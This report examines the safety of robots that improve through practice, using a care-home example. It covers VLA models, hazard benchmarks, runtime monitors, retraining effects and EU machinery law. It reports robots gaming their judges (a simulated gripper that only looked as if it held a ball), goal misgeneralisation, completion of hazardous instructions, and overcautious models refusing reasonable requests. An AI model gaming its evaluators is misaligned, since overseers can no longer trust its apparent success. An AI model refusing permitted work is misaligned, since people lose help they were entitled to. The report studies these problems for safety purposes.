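Accuracy depended mainly on what the judge had to see. Judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully seated. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind. Success in handing over a cup also depends on contact, including whether the resident's fingers have closed round the handle and whether the gripper is pressing on her thumb.

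The obvious remedies helped little. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone in the same comparison. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that determined the outcome improved the best judge by 2.3 percentage points. When the evidence was unclear, judges tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning did not correct this. Navasardyan and colleagues traced this tendency in detail in only one model.

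As with human raters, a judge's mistakes do more damage when they favour one kind of failure than when they are random, because the robot then learns to fail that way more often. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good handovers and 20% of bad ones. A careful handover that works 90% of the time will pass in 74% of attempts. Suppose the robot also sometimes leaves the cup balanced against the resident's hand, and the judge accepts this 95% of the time because it looks finished from the camera's angle. Practice will then favour balancing the cup over the careful handover. Researchers call this exploiting the judge, and it requires no intention to deceive.

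OpenAI's simulated gripper exploited human raters in the same way, by learning to look as if it were holding a ball. Navasardyan and colleagues tested judges on finished recordings and trained no policy against them, so their results show that the judges make exploitable errors, but not how often a practising robot would find them. The tendency to answer "success" also matters for systems like that of Yu and colleagues, in which a vision-language model picks out the failures to practise on. If the model mistakes a failure for a success, the robot never practises on it in the simulator.

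### Beyond the teachers

Developers want robots to surpass their teachers through practice. Amin and colleagues' aims include making robots faster and more robust than they are under human remote control. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots succeeded more often on all five tasks than six people steering the same kind of robot remotely, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. In phone packing, the robots succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the people. Steering a robot remotely is awkward, so the result does not mean that the robots pack phones better than people do with their own hands.

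Practice can improve on recorded movements because training repeatedly selects the better ones. Every set of recordings contains better and worse passages. One recording might include a quick reach, and another a secure grip. Training favours the better passages, the robot's next attempts vary around them, and training selects again. After several rounds, the policy may combine passages in ways, or at speeds, that no person recorded. Many of these movements will be safer than the originals because the robot will fumble less and therefore spill less.

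The teachers also never had a chance to examine these movements. A carer who always walks round the chair has no reason to ask what happens when a robot's arm crosses the armrest at twice her speed. An assessment of the demonstrations may not hold for the new movement, as with a robot whose body is unlike its teacher's, but here the robot's movements can differ more from the demonstrations with every round of practice.

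Supervisors also find it harder to keep up. Once the T-shirt policy was nearly as fast as the expert who had supplied its data, Amin and colleagues struggled to correct it, so for that task they relied only on the robot's own attempts. In the care home, a supervisor who could stop a 12-second handover may be too late to stop an 8-second one.

How far a policy drifts from human behaviour depends partly on how much human data its training retains. Amin and colleagues keep the demonstrations in the training data and restart each round from the same pretrained model, which they found useful for avoiding drift. Yu and colleagues continue to train on the original demonstrations during reinforcement learning. The fleet method leaves out the human recordings once practice begins, so from then on the policy copies only actions that robots took. People don't have to provide corrections, but of these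 methods it does the least to keep the robot's movements familiar.

### Supervision, resets and staged release

Developers respond to these risks mainly by controlling how practice happens. Operators monitored the robots for safety throughout the 96-robot run. With π*0.6, an expert could take over to prevent a catastrophic failure, and the policy then learned from the correction how to avoid the next one. In both projects, people also reset the scene after an attempt, which stops one mistake from causing another. Without resets, a care-home robot that spilled something during practice might make its next delivery across a wet floor.

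These are real protections, but they depend on human labour that the same researchers hope to reduce. Amin and colleagues describe the need for human labels, corrections and resets as a limitation to overcome. The fleet method is designed to work without corrections. Yu and colleagues need a person only to film the workspace once, at the start. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety, although fewer interventions may cut costs.

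Supervision also produces little evidence about safety unless someone records it. Amin and colleagues report success rates and successful completions per hour. Neither measures how often a supervisor stepped in to prevent an injury or how close the arm came to anyone.

Staged release adds a check between practice and use. In the scheme Gao and colleagues outline, a newly trained policy must be validated before it is released, and releasing it does not activate it on any robot. A care home could keep using the old policy while testers try the new one on a robot with an empty cup.

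The training of π*0.6 allows time for such a check, because the robots collect a batch of attempts before the researchers retrain the policy. However, the researchers chose batches for convenience and regard continuous updating as a promising direction. The fleet study is already closer to that, since its robots receive new versions of the policy while they practise. Its results also suggest that long waits between updates might reduce performance. With 16 robots packing phones, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 steps, although updating every 100 steps gave only 75.0%. If a safety test takes longer than the best interval between updates, the developer has to accept slower improvement or let the robots practise with an untested policy.

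## Why a more capable robot can do more harm

Practice makes a robot fumble less, which often makes it safer. But a more skilled robot can finish tasks it should have refused, or complete the wrong task where a clumsier one would have failed. People also let a robot work closer to them once it seems dependable, so its remaining errors are more likely to hurt someone.

### Hazardous tasks that need only ordinary skills

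Handing a baby a toy takes much the same movement as handing the baby a knife. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests VLAs on pairs of tasks like these. Each unsafe task has safe counterparts that take place in the same simulated setting, start from matching positions and need the same skill, but differ in the object or its destination. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. If a robot can put it on the tray but doesn't put it on the cooktop, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

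The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios, and the main experiment used ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks and never showed them an unsafe instruction. They then tested an early and a final version of each model on both tasks in every pair.

As robots became more skilled, they also completed more unsafe tasks. In one pair of tasks, the robot had to pour a liquid either into an ordinary container or onto electronics. The early version of π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, scored 0% on both. The final version completed the safe task in 24% of attempts and the unsafe one in 18%.

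A clumsy robot can look careful if only completion rates are measured, because it may carry a metal fork all the way to a socket and then drop it. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the gripper or the object reached a critical position, from which continuing the movement would cause harm. The table averages the ten pairs for the final version of each model.

| Model | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Critical position reached in unsafe task |
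|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the fewest hazardous tasks, but it could hardly do the safe ones either. Each of the four models completed unsafe tasks 82% to 91% as often as safe ones. π0 reached the critical position in unsafe tasks nearly twice as often as it finished them, so a steadier grip alone could lead it to complete many more. The clearest exception to the similar completion rates was microwaving an egg, which π0 completed in 7% of attempts, against 18% for the matching safe task. π0 also approached the objects less often in that task. It may have responded to the hazard, or the egg may have been unfamiliar.

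Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0 on a real arm. They replaced the baby with a soft mannequin, left the cigarette unlit and unplugged the power strip. A supervisor with an emergency stop watched all 100 trials of each instruction. The researchers also trained a second version of the policy, adding one refusal example for every safe demonstration. In a refusal example, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, begins the harmless part of the task, approaches the objects and returns to its resting position. Software generates these movements, so nobody has to act out the hazard.

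| Hazard in the unsafe task | Safe, no refusals | Unsafe, no refusals | Safe, with refusals | Unsafe, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into a power outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette dangerously | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
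| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Skill and safety therefore did not have to trade off in this experiment. The policy trained only on safe tasks applied its skill to unsafe ones because it had no examples of refusing. If a robot can perform a movement with probability q and refuses a hazardous instruction with probability r, it carries out the instruction with probability q(1 − r). Training on safe tasks raises q but leaves r close to zero, while training on examples of refusal raises r.

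Suppose the care-home robot gets 20 requests a day that it ought to decline, such as hot tea for a resident who cannot hold a cup. If it never refuses, raising its skill from 40% to 90% increases the number of bad requests it completes from 8 a day to 18. If it refuses 99% of them, the same gain in skill increases the number from 0.08 a day to 0.18. Harm still rises in proportion to skill, but from a much lower level because the robot attempts far fewer bad requests.

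The 99% is hard to achieve. The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the experiment does not show how the policy would treat a hazard nobody had thought to include. In simulation, refusal training cut π0's unsafe completions from 33% to 4%, and the remaining failures were concentrated in twins that look alike. Many care-home hazards are this hard to distinguish from safe situations. When a robot hands over a cup of tea, a tremor in the resident's hand may be the only difference. Later retraining can also remove the refusals.

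### The right skill for the wrong goal

A robot can also receive a harmless instruction and competently do something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in simple video games. In CoinRun, a character was trained with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Its behaviour served the goal of reaching the end, which had matched the intended goal only because the coin had always been there.

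Langosco and colleagues call this pattern *goal misgeneralisation*. A system that crashes into the first obstacle has instead lost its capability. To separate the two failures, they compare two explanations of a recorded movement τ. In the first, the system is pursuing some reward, and averaging the probability of τ over the possible rewards gives p_agt(τ). In the second, the system is running a fixed program with no goal, and averaging over the possible programs gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies to a machine without beliefs or intentions.

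This happens only when training is varied enough to teach a skill that works in new places and some other goal coincides with the intended one there. Neither condition is unusual. In another game, the researchers rewarded the character for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had been correct throughout, but the character had no way to learn from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

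Suppose that, in all the care-home robot's recordings, the resident who takes tea sits by the window. The robot could learn to bring tea to the window seat rather than to that resident. Then someone who chokes on thin liquids sits there instead. A clumsy robot might get stuck behind a chair, but a skilful one would go round the furniture, keep the cup level and hand the tea to the person who could choke on it. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a system can use all its abilities to reach a bad outcome.

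Improving the robot's planning may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the result it scores highest. Better predictions should reduce clumsy mistakes, but they also make the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome if the scores are biased.

Similar failures now appear in robots that learn from demonstrations. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs new instructions in simulated scenes where they had learned other tasks. The model π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and completed its old training task in 60.9%. With no instruction, it still completed 51.7% of the standard tasks, so the sight of the scene was often enough to trigger the learned behaviour. Lack of skill explains only part of this, because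 removing the object used in the old task doubled the average success of three models on the same new instructions, from 20% to 40%.

The same study also tested a real arm with three identical white cups. The policy had 20 demonstrations of the task with the middle cup and one each with the left and right cups. The gripper touched the left cup in 20% of trials when the instruction named it, and the right cup in 30%. These are rough estimates because each instruction had only ten trials, but the care-home robot would face a similar task every day, with several identical cups on a tray and a thickened drink in one of them.

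*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes a simulated experiment that separated grasping from choosing the right object. Each object appeared in three of five places during training and in the other two during the test. Success fell from 44% in the familiar places to 0% in the new ones. The arm still grasped some object in 31% of attempts, down from 57%, so part of the grasping skill was lost too. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes similar behavior in scenes with a single object, which the policies tended to grasp even when the instruction named something else.

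### Breaking the false connection

Training data can help prevent a system from learning an accidental goal if it includes cases where that goal and the intended one require different actions. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. More data does not necessarily help. Emukpere and colleagues gave a small VLA 100,000 demonstrations with objects placed at random across the whole table, but it succeeded only 2% of the time.

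Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, explain mathematically why robot data so often lacks such cases. Developers tend to combine collections from different places, each with its own cameras and tasks. Suppose there are two equally large collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each. The strength of the false connection between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

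Ī = 4/(C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints in both collections, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera's position gives away the task completely. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 and Ī falls to 0.25.

Xing and colleagues tested the idea by training π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot often performed the task it had learned from the current viewpoint, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, the confusion disappeared and success on the swapped tasks rose to 75%. In simulation, however, going from two viewpoints to ten reduced another model's success to zero, because each new viewpoint was used for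 only one task.

A care home could apply this by recording different residents in the window seat and the same resident in different seats, but someone has to suspect the false connection first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a method that depends less on foresight. Ordinary training maximises the average score. If a different person sits by the window in only one practice delivery in 1,000, a robot that always serves the window seat gets at most 0.1% of deliveries wrong as a result, and training may never correct it. The method instead minimises the largest *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the score the policy gets there, so the rare delivery counts in full. In simulated grid worlds, policies trained with regret-based methods misgeneralised less than policies trained on random variations. The regret-based methods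 did not always find the ideal policy, and they can only use situations that the simulator can generate.

Developers can also strengthen the instruction's influence after training. Fang and colleagues computed each action twice, once with the instruction (a₁) and once without it (a₀), and had the robot perform

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

Setting ω above 1 amplifies the changes that the instruction makes. With a separate network supplying a₀, this raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Setting ω too high made the robot's movements less accurate, so making a robot follow instructions more closely can also make its handling less reliable.

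### More trust and more time near people

A robot that makes fewer errors can still cause more injuries if it spends more time near people. Suppose an early care-home robot makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and works mostly in empty corridors, with a person in reach 1% of the time. If errors are equally likely at any moment, it makes a dangerous error with someone in reach about once in 100,000 hours. A better robot makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, so the staff let it hand out drinks, which puts someone in reach 50% of the time. It makes a dangerous error with someone in reach about once in 20,000 hours.

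The better robot is ten times as reliable but causes five times as many contacts. In general, if λ is the rate of dangerous errors and e is the share of time with a person in reach, the rate of contacts is λe. In a fleet of 100 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, contacts would rise from 5 a year to 25. To keep the total at 5, the new robot could make no more than one dangerous error in 50,000 hours.

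These figures are invented. The calculation would overstate the number or severity of contacts for a robot that slows down near people, and understate the number for a robot whose hardest task is the handover, because more of its errors would happen near people. The extra contacts may also be worth accepting if the robot prevents more scalds by tired carers than it causes. But a manufacturer that reports only the tenfold fall in errors has omitted the number of contacts, which is needed to judge whether residents are safer.

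The calculation assumes that people are allowed closer to a robot because its performance has improved, but they may trust it sooner than that. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 volunteers followed the robot's directions, although half had just seen it navigate badly. The study was small, and the volunteers may have assumed that researchers would not put them in real danger. Still, it suggests that people can trust a robot before its performance justifies it.

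Having a carer watch the robot gives limited protection, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for failures and take over. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date grasp of what the machine is doing, and both fade when the machine does the work. People are also bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most training for its operators.

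In the care home, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts beside the early robot would see a dangerous error about once in 125 shifts. A supervisor beside the better robot would see one about once in 1,250 shifts, or more than five years of full-time work. By then the supervisor may have stopped expecting errors. Uber's self-driving test car also had a supervisor at the wheel when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

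An incident during Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) shows on a small scale how human error can become dangerous once a robot works. Two teams of Anthropic staff, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch a ball. One team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and got its robot moving while the other was still struggling to connect. The first team then told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The team could make this mistake only because its robot worked. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Members of both teams also guessed that those without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software. If they were right, this would fit Bainbridge's point about lost understanding.

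### Better at recognising hazards

Greater capability can also make a robot safer. A simple sensor only measures distance, but a model that understands images may recognise that the person nearby is a child and the drink is hot. On this view, the problems above occur because robots have learned to move but not yet to judge what is safe, and better models should correct this.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests part of this argument. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark, along with written sets of rules, called constitutions, to guide a robot's behaviour. Automatically amending one constitution raised the rate of agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

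The second version uses scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that three leading models of September 2025 correctly named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. Models did worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, with best scores of 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. In 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified, to within half a second, the last moment when an injury could be prevented.

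The models did worst at staying within a particular robot's physical limits. Each model received a picture of objects and a rule, such as a maximum weight, and had to point only to the objects the robot could handle. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models erred most often over the shape and type of the gripper. All the models improved when they reasoned longer before answering, but a robot about to let go of a cup has little time for that. The smaller, faster models that suit a robot's onboard computer generally scored lower.

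Newer models do better at refusing, though the evidence comes from another benchmark. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenes from generated videos. The models had to identify the risk, propose a workable next step and choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or continuing with precautions. With single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never chose to proceed with a harmful request, while GPT-6 Astra chose to proceed in 0.4% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B in 18%. This supports the claim that more capable models recognise more hazards.

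Recognising a hazard was easier than dealing with it. Opus 5.5 chose the right kind of response in 72.6% of the single-image cases, but got the whole decision right in only 56.1%. Astra got the whole decision right in 55.8%. Both were also too cautious. When the correct response was to proceed, Opus 5.5 chose something else 49.2% of the time and Astra 41.7%. A care-home robot with that habit would refuse many reasonable requests, such as making a cup of tea. Safety training improved small models' overall scores but also made them hand over to a person too early in situations from which they could have recovered.

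These tests also don't show whether a model acts on its judgment, because the models answered questions about images and did not control an arm. In HazardArena, a separate vision-language model judged the scenes and flagged every electrical and fire hazard, including kinds that did not stop the VLAs. Chen and colleagues suspect that training for action suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge that the underlying model already has. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise argues that such training gradually weakens the link between words and images.

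One way to use that knowledge is to run the judge alongside the policy, but the judge in HazardArena missed every hazard to property and took about three seconds per answer. Google DeepMind uses layers of safeguards for its own robots, and *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The company's models can detect people entering the work area and are meant to stop, but it warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care home that relied on it for protection would not have a rate of dangerous failures to put in its risk assessment.

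## How each update weakens the evidence that a robot is safe

A failure rate applies to the robot that was measured, and a learning robot may soon change. The maker of the care-home robot might collect data from a month of deliveries, retrain the policy on it and send the new version to every home. The new version may well do its job better, but the old version ran all the hours in the safety record, so the maker has to decide how far those hours still count as evidence that the robot is safe.

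### What certification assumes

Eder and colleagues studied how experts assess robots that work beside people. Their main example was a draft of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative industrial robots that ISO later merged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The experts list the foreseeable hazards of the particular task that the robot and the person share, estimate the risk of each, and set limits such as a top speed for the arm and a minimum distance from the person. To do this, they need the final hardware, software, workplace and task description before anyone uses the robot. They must also assume they can predict every dangerous condition and prepare for it.

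A robot that learns new tasks on site breaks these assumptions. Suppose a carer shows the care-home robot how to bring soup. This changes the robot's policy, so it is no longer the robot that the experts assessed. Their task description did not include soup, and their list of hazards did not cover a wide, full bowl, which spills more easily than a cup. The carer, who is not a safety expert and stands within reach of the arm, now decides what the task is. Eder and colleagues conclude that each new task needs its own safety assessment. The teaching also needs one, because a robot that learns by trial and error tries bad actions as well as good ones.

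A monthly update from the manufacturer disrupts the safety evidence less than a lesson from a carer, because the manufacturer can finish the new version, describe its tasks and assess it before release. The assumptions behind the evidence then hold until the next update, provided that the assessment is quick enough to repeat every month.

### Checking the robot as it works

Eder and colleagues propose moving part of the assessment to run time, while the robot is working. They build on what the computer scientist John Rushby called "just-in-time certification" in 2007. If a robot's behaviour never changed, assessors would compare it with a list of safety requirements before release. If a computer can make that comparison, it can do so again after the robot learns something new. Engineers write the requirements in a formal language and derive from them a monitor, a program that checks the robot's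 behaviour and prevents violations. The monitor has less to check than the assessors did because it examines only what the robot is doing now, not everything the robot could do.

A rule such as "never carry an open cup above a seated person's lap" would apply to every version of the policy, so evidence that the monitor enforces it would still hold after an update. But the monitor enforces only the requirements that people wrote down. It relies less on the machine being finished, but still assumes that people can list the hazards in advance. Rushby meant his approach to complement assessment before release, which is still necessary.

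Some newer monitors don't need a list of hazards. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one for policies that output action chunks. Such a policy plans the same moment more than once, and sharp disagreement between successive plans suggests that it is about to fail. A vision-language model separately checks whether the task is making progress. Neither check needs recordings of past failures. However, both look for failure at the task, so they can miss a robot that swings a cup smoothly across someone's lap while doing its task successfully.

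### How much a clean record proves

Suppose one version of the policy completes n trials without a dangerous error. If the true probability of such an error is p per trial, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After one clean day of 10,000 movements, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The robot could still be making three dangerous movements a day on average.

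Most robot experiments are far smaller than that. In the HazardArena tests on a real arm, the policy trained to refuse never handed a dangerous object to the mannequin in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

The same rule works for time, so T clean hours support a bound of 3/T per hour. Suppose the maker wants to show that the policy makes fewer than one dangerous error in a million hours, the limit for dangerous failures of a safety function at performance level d. Nobody can calculate the policy's error rate from its parts, so the maker would need 3 million clean hours, or 342 years of continuous running by one robot. A fleet of 100 robots, collecting 73,000 hours a month, would need about 41 months.

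If the maker updates the fleet every month, no version accumulates more than 73,000 hours. The bound is then 3/73,000, or about one dangerous error in 24,000 hours, which is 41 times weaker than the target. If a single error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/T.

A clean month is also weak evidence that an update did no harm. If the policy makes one dangerous error in a million hours, the fleet has a 93% chance of a clean month. If an update makes the policy ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 48%. Only a much worse update would almost certainly cause an error within the month. If it made the policy 100 times as dangerous, the chance of a clean month would be less than 0.1%.

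These figures assume that the hours of operation resemble future use, that errors occur independently and that somebody notices each error. Real fleets can violate all three assumptions. For example, running 100 robots in homes with the same mugs provides no evidence about how they would handle a different mug, and a frightened resident may not report a near miss.

Simulation can supply test hours faster. Eder and colleagues suggest that a policy should run on the real robot only after it has passed a virtual assessment. They also describe mixed set-ups in which real people work with a simulated robot, which could show the effects of tiredness or inattention without putting anyone at risk. But a simulated hour provides weaker evidence than a real one if the simulated residents are steadier or more alike than real residents.

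### When an old record counts for a new version

Some evidence remains valid because it concerns parts that the update doesn't change. If the laser scanner and brakes stay the same, so does their dangerous failure rate. But the arm's stopping distance grows with roughly the square of its speed, so the old stopping tests hold only if something outside the policy still limits that speed.

For the policy itself, the maker could count old hours at a discount. Let w be the share of its value that an hour keeps at each update, and H the hours collected between updates. After many clean updates, the record is worth

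H/(1 − w)

hours. With H = 73,000 and w = 0.5, that is 146,000 hours, and the bound is still about 20 times too weak. To reach 3 million hours, w would have to be about 0.976. The maker would be claiming that each update leaves nearly 98% of the evidence valid, and clean hours alone cannot show that.

Comparing the two versions gives a better basis for the claim. The maker can feed the observations recorded during old deliveries into the new policy and see where its actions differ. If the two versions behave alike except in situations that arise δ times an hour, the new version's rate of dangerous errors can exceed the old one's by at most δ. Testers can then concentrate on those situations. But the recording can't show what would have happened after the new policy chose a different action. Two networks also rarely output exactly the same motion, so someone has to decide which differences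 are too small to matter.

### What retraining does to old skills

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A neural network that continues training on only new data may lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an update that teaches the care-home robot to carry soup could make it worse at carrying tea.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on real robot arms. They taught the VLA π0.5 a sequence of five one-armed tasks and a separate sequence of five two-armed tasks. The tasks included stacking objects and folding clothes. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with credit for partly completed attempts.

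| Training method | Average score, one-armed tasks | Average score, two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with old recordings mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without the old recordings, the score on the second one-armed task fell to 0, but the most recently learned task still scored 85 in one sequence and 93.3 in the other. A tester who tried only the new skill would have missed the drop to 0.

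Mixing in old recordings is called replay. Keeping 2% of them was enough to prevent any average drop in scores on earlier tasks, but only if the developer also used them often in training. When only 5% of training batches came from the old recordings, those scores dropped by about 21 points on average.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also shows that developers need replay and that it works well, although its results appear to contradict those above. The experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. With replay of about 20% of the old data, two large pretrained VLAs forgot almost nothing, while smaller policies trained from scratch forgot much more. Without replay, the large models also failed, and on one group of tasks their success rates on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points.

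Researchers disagree about how far to trust the simulated results. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tasks resemble each other too closely, and that the models' earlier training may have included them. They also object that some studies calculated the scaling of the robot's motions from all the tasks, including those it had not yet learned. These are good reasons to prefer tests on real arms. But the losses without replay were large both in simulation and on real arms, and because the studies scored them differently, the figures do not show how much simulation understates the problem.

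The simulated work also found that a few more training steps could quickly restore a skill that seemed lost. This helps a developer who notices the loss before release, but otherwise a resident would encounter the robot before the skill had been restored.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than copying new demonstrations. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a VLA propose several action chunks for each recorded situation, then rewarded those closest to the demonstrator's and penalized large departures from a reference policy. When the VLA learned LIBERO tasks in sequence, its average success rate was 22% higher than with ordinary copying. The team used real robots only to test learning several tasks together, so the evidence of reduced forgetting comes from simulation.

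All of this work scored task completion, which leaves out how close the cup passes to people's faces.

### What retraining does to refusals

A refusal is also learned behaviour, and further training can weaken it. The clearest evidence comes from a model that answers questions but does not control a robot. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) retrained Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model already trained for safety, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions about ordinary images, and another model scored how harmful its answers were from 0 to 100. Each score was for the most harmful of three answers.

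The average rose from 1.4 before retraining to 70.7 after. On questions without images, it reached only 41.2. When Gulati and Raval retrained far fewer parameters, the scores were 39.1 with images and 1.2 without. A developer who tested that model only on text would have concluded that its safety training was intact. Further training on harmless answers reduced the damage but did not remove it.

Gulati and Raval chose harmful data on purpose, whereas a care-home update would consist mostly of ordinary deliveries. They report substantial damage even when only 10% of the examples were harmful, but the score they give for that test, 39.12, is identical to the one for the smaller retraining, so one of the two may be a mistake. The experiment shows that narrow retraining can have broad effects on a model of the kind that many VLAs build on, but not that new recordings of tea deliveries would stop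 a robot from refusing.

The results on forgetting still make that plausible. If the monthly data contain only completed deliveries, the robot could forget how to refuse, just as it could forget any other old skill missing from the new data. With 20 bad requests a day and 90% skill, as in the earlier example, an update that cut refusals from 99% to 50% would raise the number of bad requests completed from 0.18 a day to 9, while the success rate on ordinary deliveries stayed the same. An obvious precaution is to replay the refusal examples in every round of training and repeat the refusal tests on every version.

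### European rules for machines that change

European machinery law covers the care-home robot, which ISO 10218:2025 does not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It has special provisions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that can be foreseen, when the machine goes on the market, as an intended result of that evolution. The regulation also sets requirements for the control system and its records.

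| Requirement | Meaning for the care-home robot |
|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The maker defines where the arm may go, and every later version stays within it |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning | Practice cannot raise the speed limit near residents |
| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times | The maker can replace a faulty policy |
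| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year | An authority can ask why the software did not stop the arm |
| A log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload | An authority can find out which version was in use |

These provisions keep the older idea that a robot's task is defined in advance. A robot may change how it brings tea, but it may bring soup only if its defined task already includes that.

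Compulsory assessment by an independent body applies more narrowly. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories that need it. Two of them cover safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such a system built in. For those machines, the assessment covers only the built-in system. If the care-home robot used a learned model to detect people and stop the arm, that model would need an independent assessment. If it used a conventional laser scanner instead, the policy could change every month without bringing the robot into either category. This is reasonable where the safety function protects people whatever the policy does, but less reassuring when the scanner cannot tell a lap from a table.

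The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving" and that the term has caused considerable debate. A robot that adjusts its own policy during deliveries seems clearly to qualify, but one whose policy stays fixed until the maker replaces it is harder to classify.

The Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A planned monthly update falls outside this definition. On a plain reading, an unplanned update that brings the cup closer to people's faces also falls outside it if none of these measures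 are needed. The definition does not depend on whether the old safety record still applies.

A law known as the digital omnibus changed how these rules relate to the EU's AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Applying both laws to the same machine might have led to overlaps, according to the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026), so most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

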